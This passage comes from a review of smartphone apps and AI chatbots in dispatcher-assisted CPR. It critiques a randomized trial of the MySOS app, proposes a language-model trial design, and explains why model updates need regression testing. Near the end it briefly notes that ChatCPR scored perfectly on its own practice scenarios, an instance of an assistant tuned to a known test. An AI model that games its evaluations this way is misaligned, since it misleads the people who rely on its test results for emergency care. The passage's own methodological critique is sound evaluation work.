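The other study, *Effect of a smartphone application on dispatcher-assisted CPR and AED response* (Thepmanee, Papukdee and Klaiangthong, 2026), tested MySOS, an app that offers CPR guidance and directions to the nearest defibrillator. It randomly assigned 190 students who had completed basic life-support training to respond to a simulated arrest with or without the app. Students using the app recognised the arrest about 8 seconds sooner but then took about 14 seconds longer to start CPR. Together, these differences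 mean that they began compressions roughly 7 seconds later. The time to the first shock and the quality of compressions did not differ significantly.

Thepmanee and colleagues suggest that handling the phone may have caused the delay, but they could not check this because they did not measure mental effort. The evidence for a delay is also fairly weak, because they compared many outcomes and the result only just reached significance. In addition, their analysis treated the responders as independent, although they worked in pairs under one dispatcher. Like counting repeated runs as new cases, this makes results look more certain than they are.

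The study found the opposite for its 50 dispatchers. CPR began 34 seconds sooner when they used the app, though the people on the scene were volunteers following a script. An app may help dispatchers but slow down lay responders.

A trial with a language model could randomly assign untrained people to a dispatcher alone, a chatbot alone, or both together. Timing should start at the collapse rather than at recognition, so that time saved at one step cannot hide a delay at the next. Sensors would record the depth and rate of compressions and any pauses, and participants would rate their mental effort afterwards. Some participants should face a person who is unconscious but breathing normally, because the trial would otherwise not penalise an assistant that tells everyone to start compressions. If half of the people coached by a dispatcher began compressions within two minutes, detecting a rise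 to 65% would take about 170 people in each group, four times as many as took part in the whole study of scripts.

### Why an update calls for a new test

Each of these results comes from a particular version of a model with particular instructions, and consumer chatbots change faster than researchers can test them. In June 2026, Çıtak (2026) reported OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default for free ChatGPT users, did better on HealthBench than the previous default, but OpenAI replaced that model seven weeks later.

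A model's displayed name is not enough to identify its version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna went into ChatGPT, while the July versions, with the same names, stayed in use in two of its other products. A researcher who tested "GPT-5.6 Sol" that month would have to specify whether it was the July or August version.

An update that raises the average score can still cause new failures. Suppose the old version fails on 30 of 300 test cases and the new one on 20. The new version might have fixed 10 failures and added none, or fixed 25 and added 15. If the added failures include choking, first responders are worse off. So a tester should run both versions on the same cases and read every answer that changed from right to wrong. The set should include past failures and cases the developer has never seen, since ChatCPR's perfect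 score on its own practice scenarios shows how easy it is to tune an assistant to a known test.

Sometimes the old version is no longer available for comparison. GPT-4o became unavailable before Heerschap and colleagues had finished their simulations, so they had to use GPT-5.2 for the last ones. A manikin trial takes months to organise, and the model being tested could easily be withdrawn before the trial ends. An ambulance service or first-aid charity can avoid this by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where the model changes only when the organisation changes it. It would then have to repeat the tests only when it updates the model or when the first-aid guidelines change.
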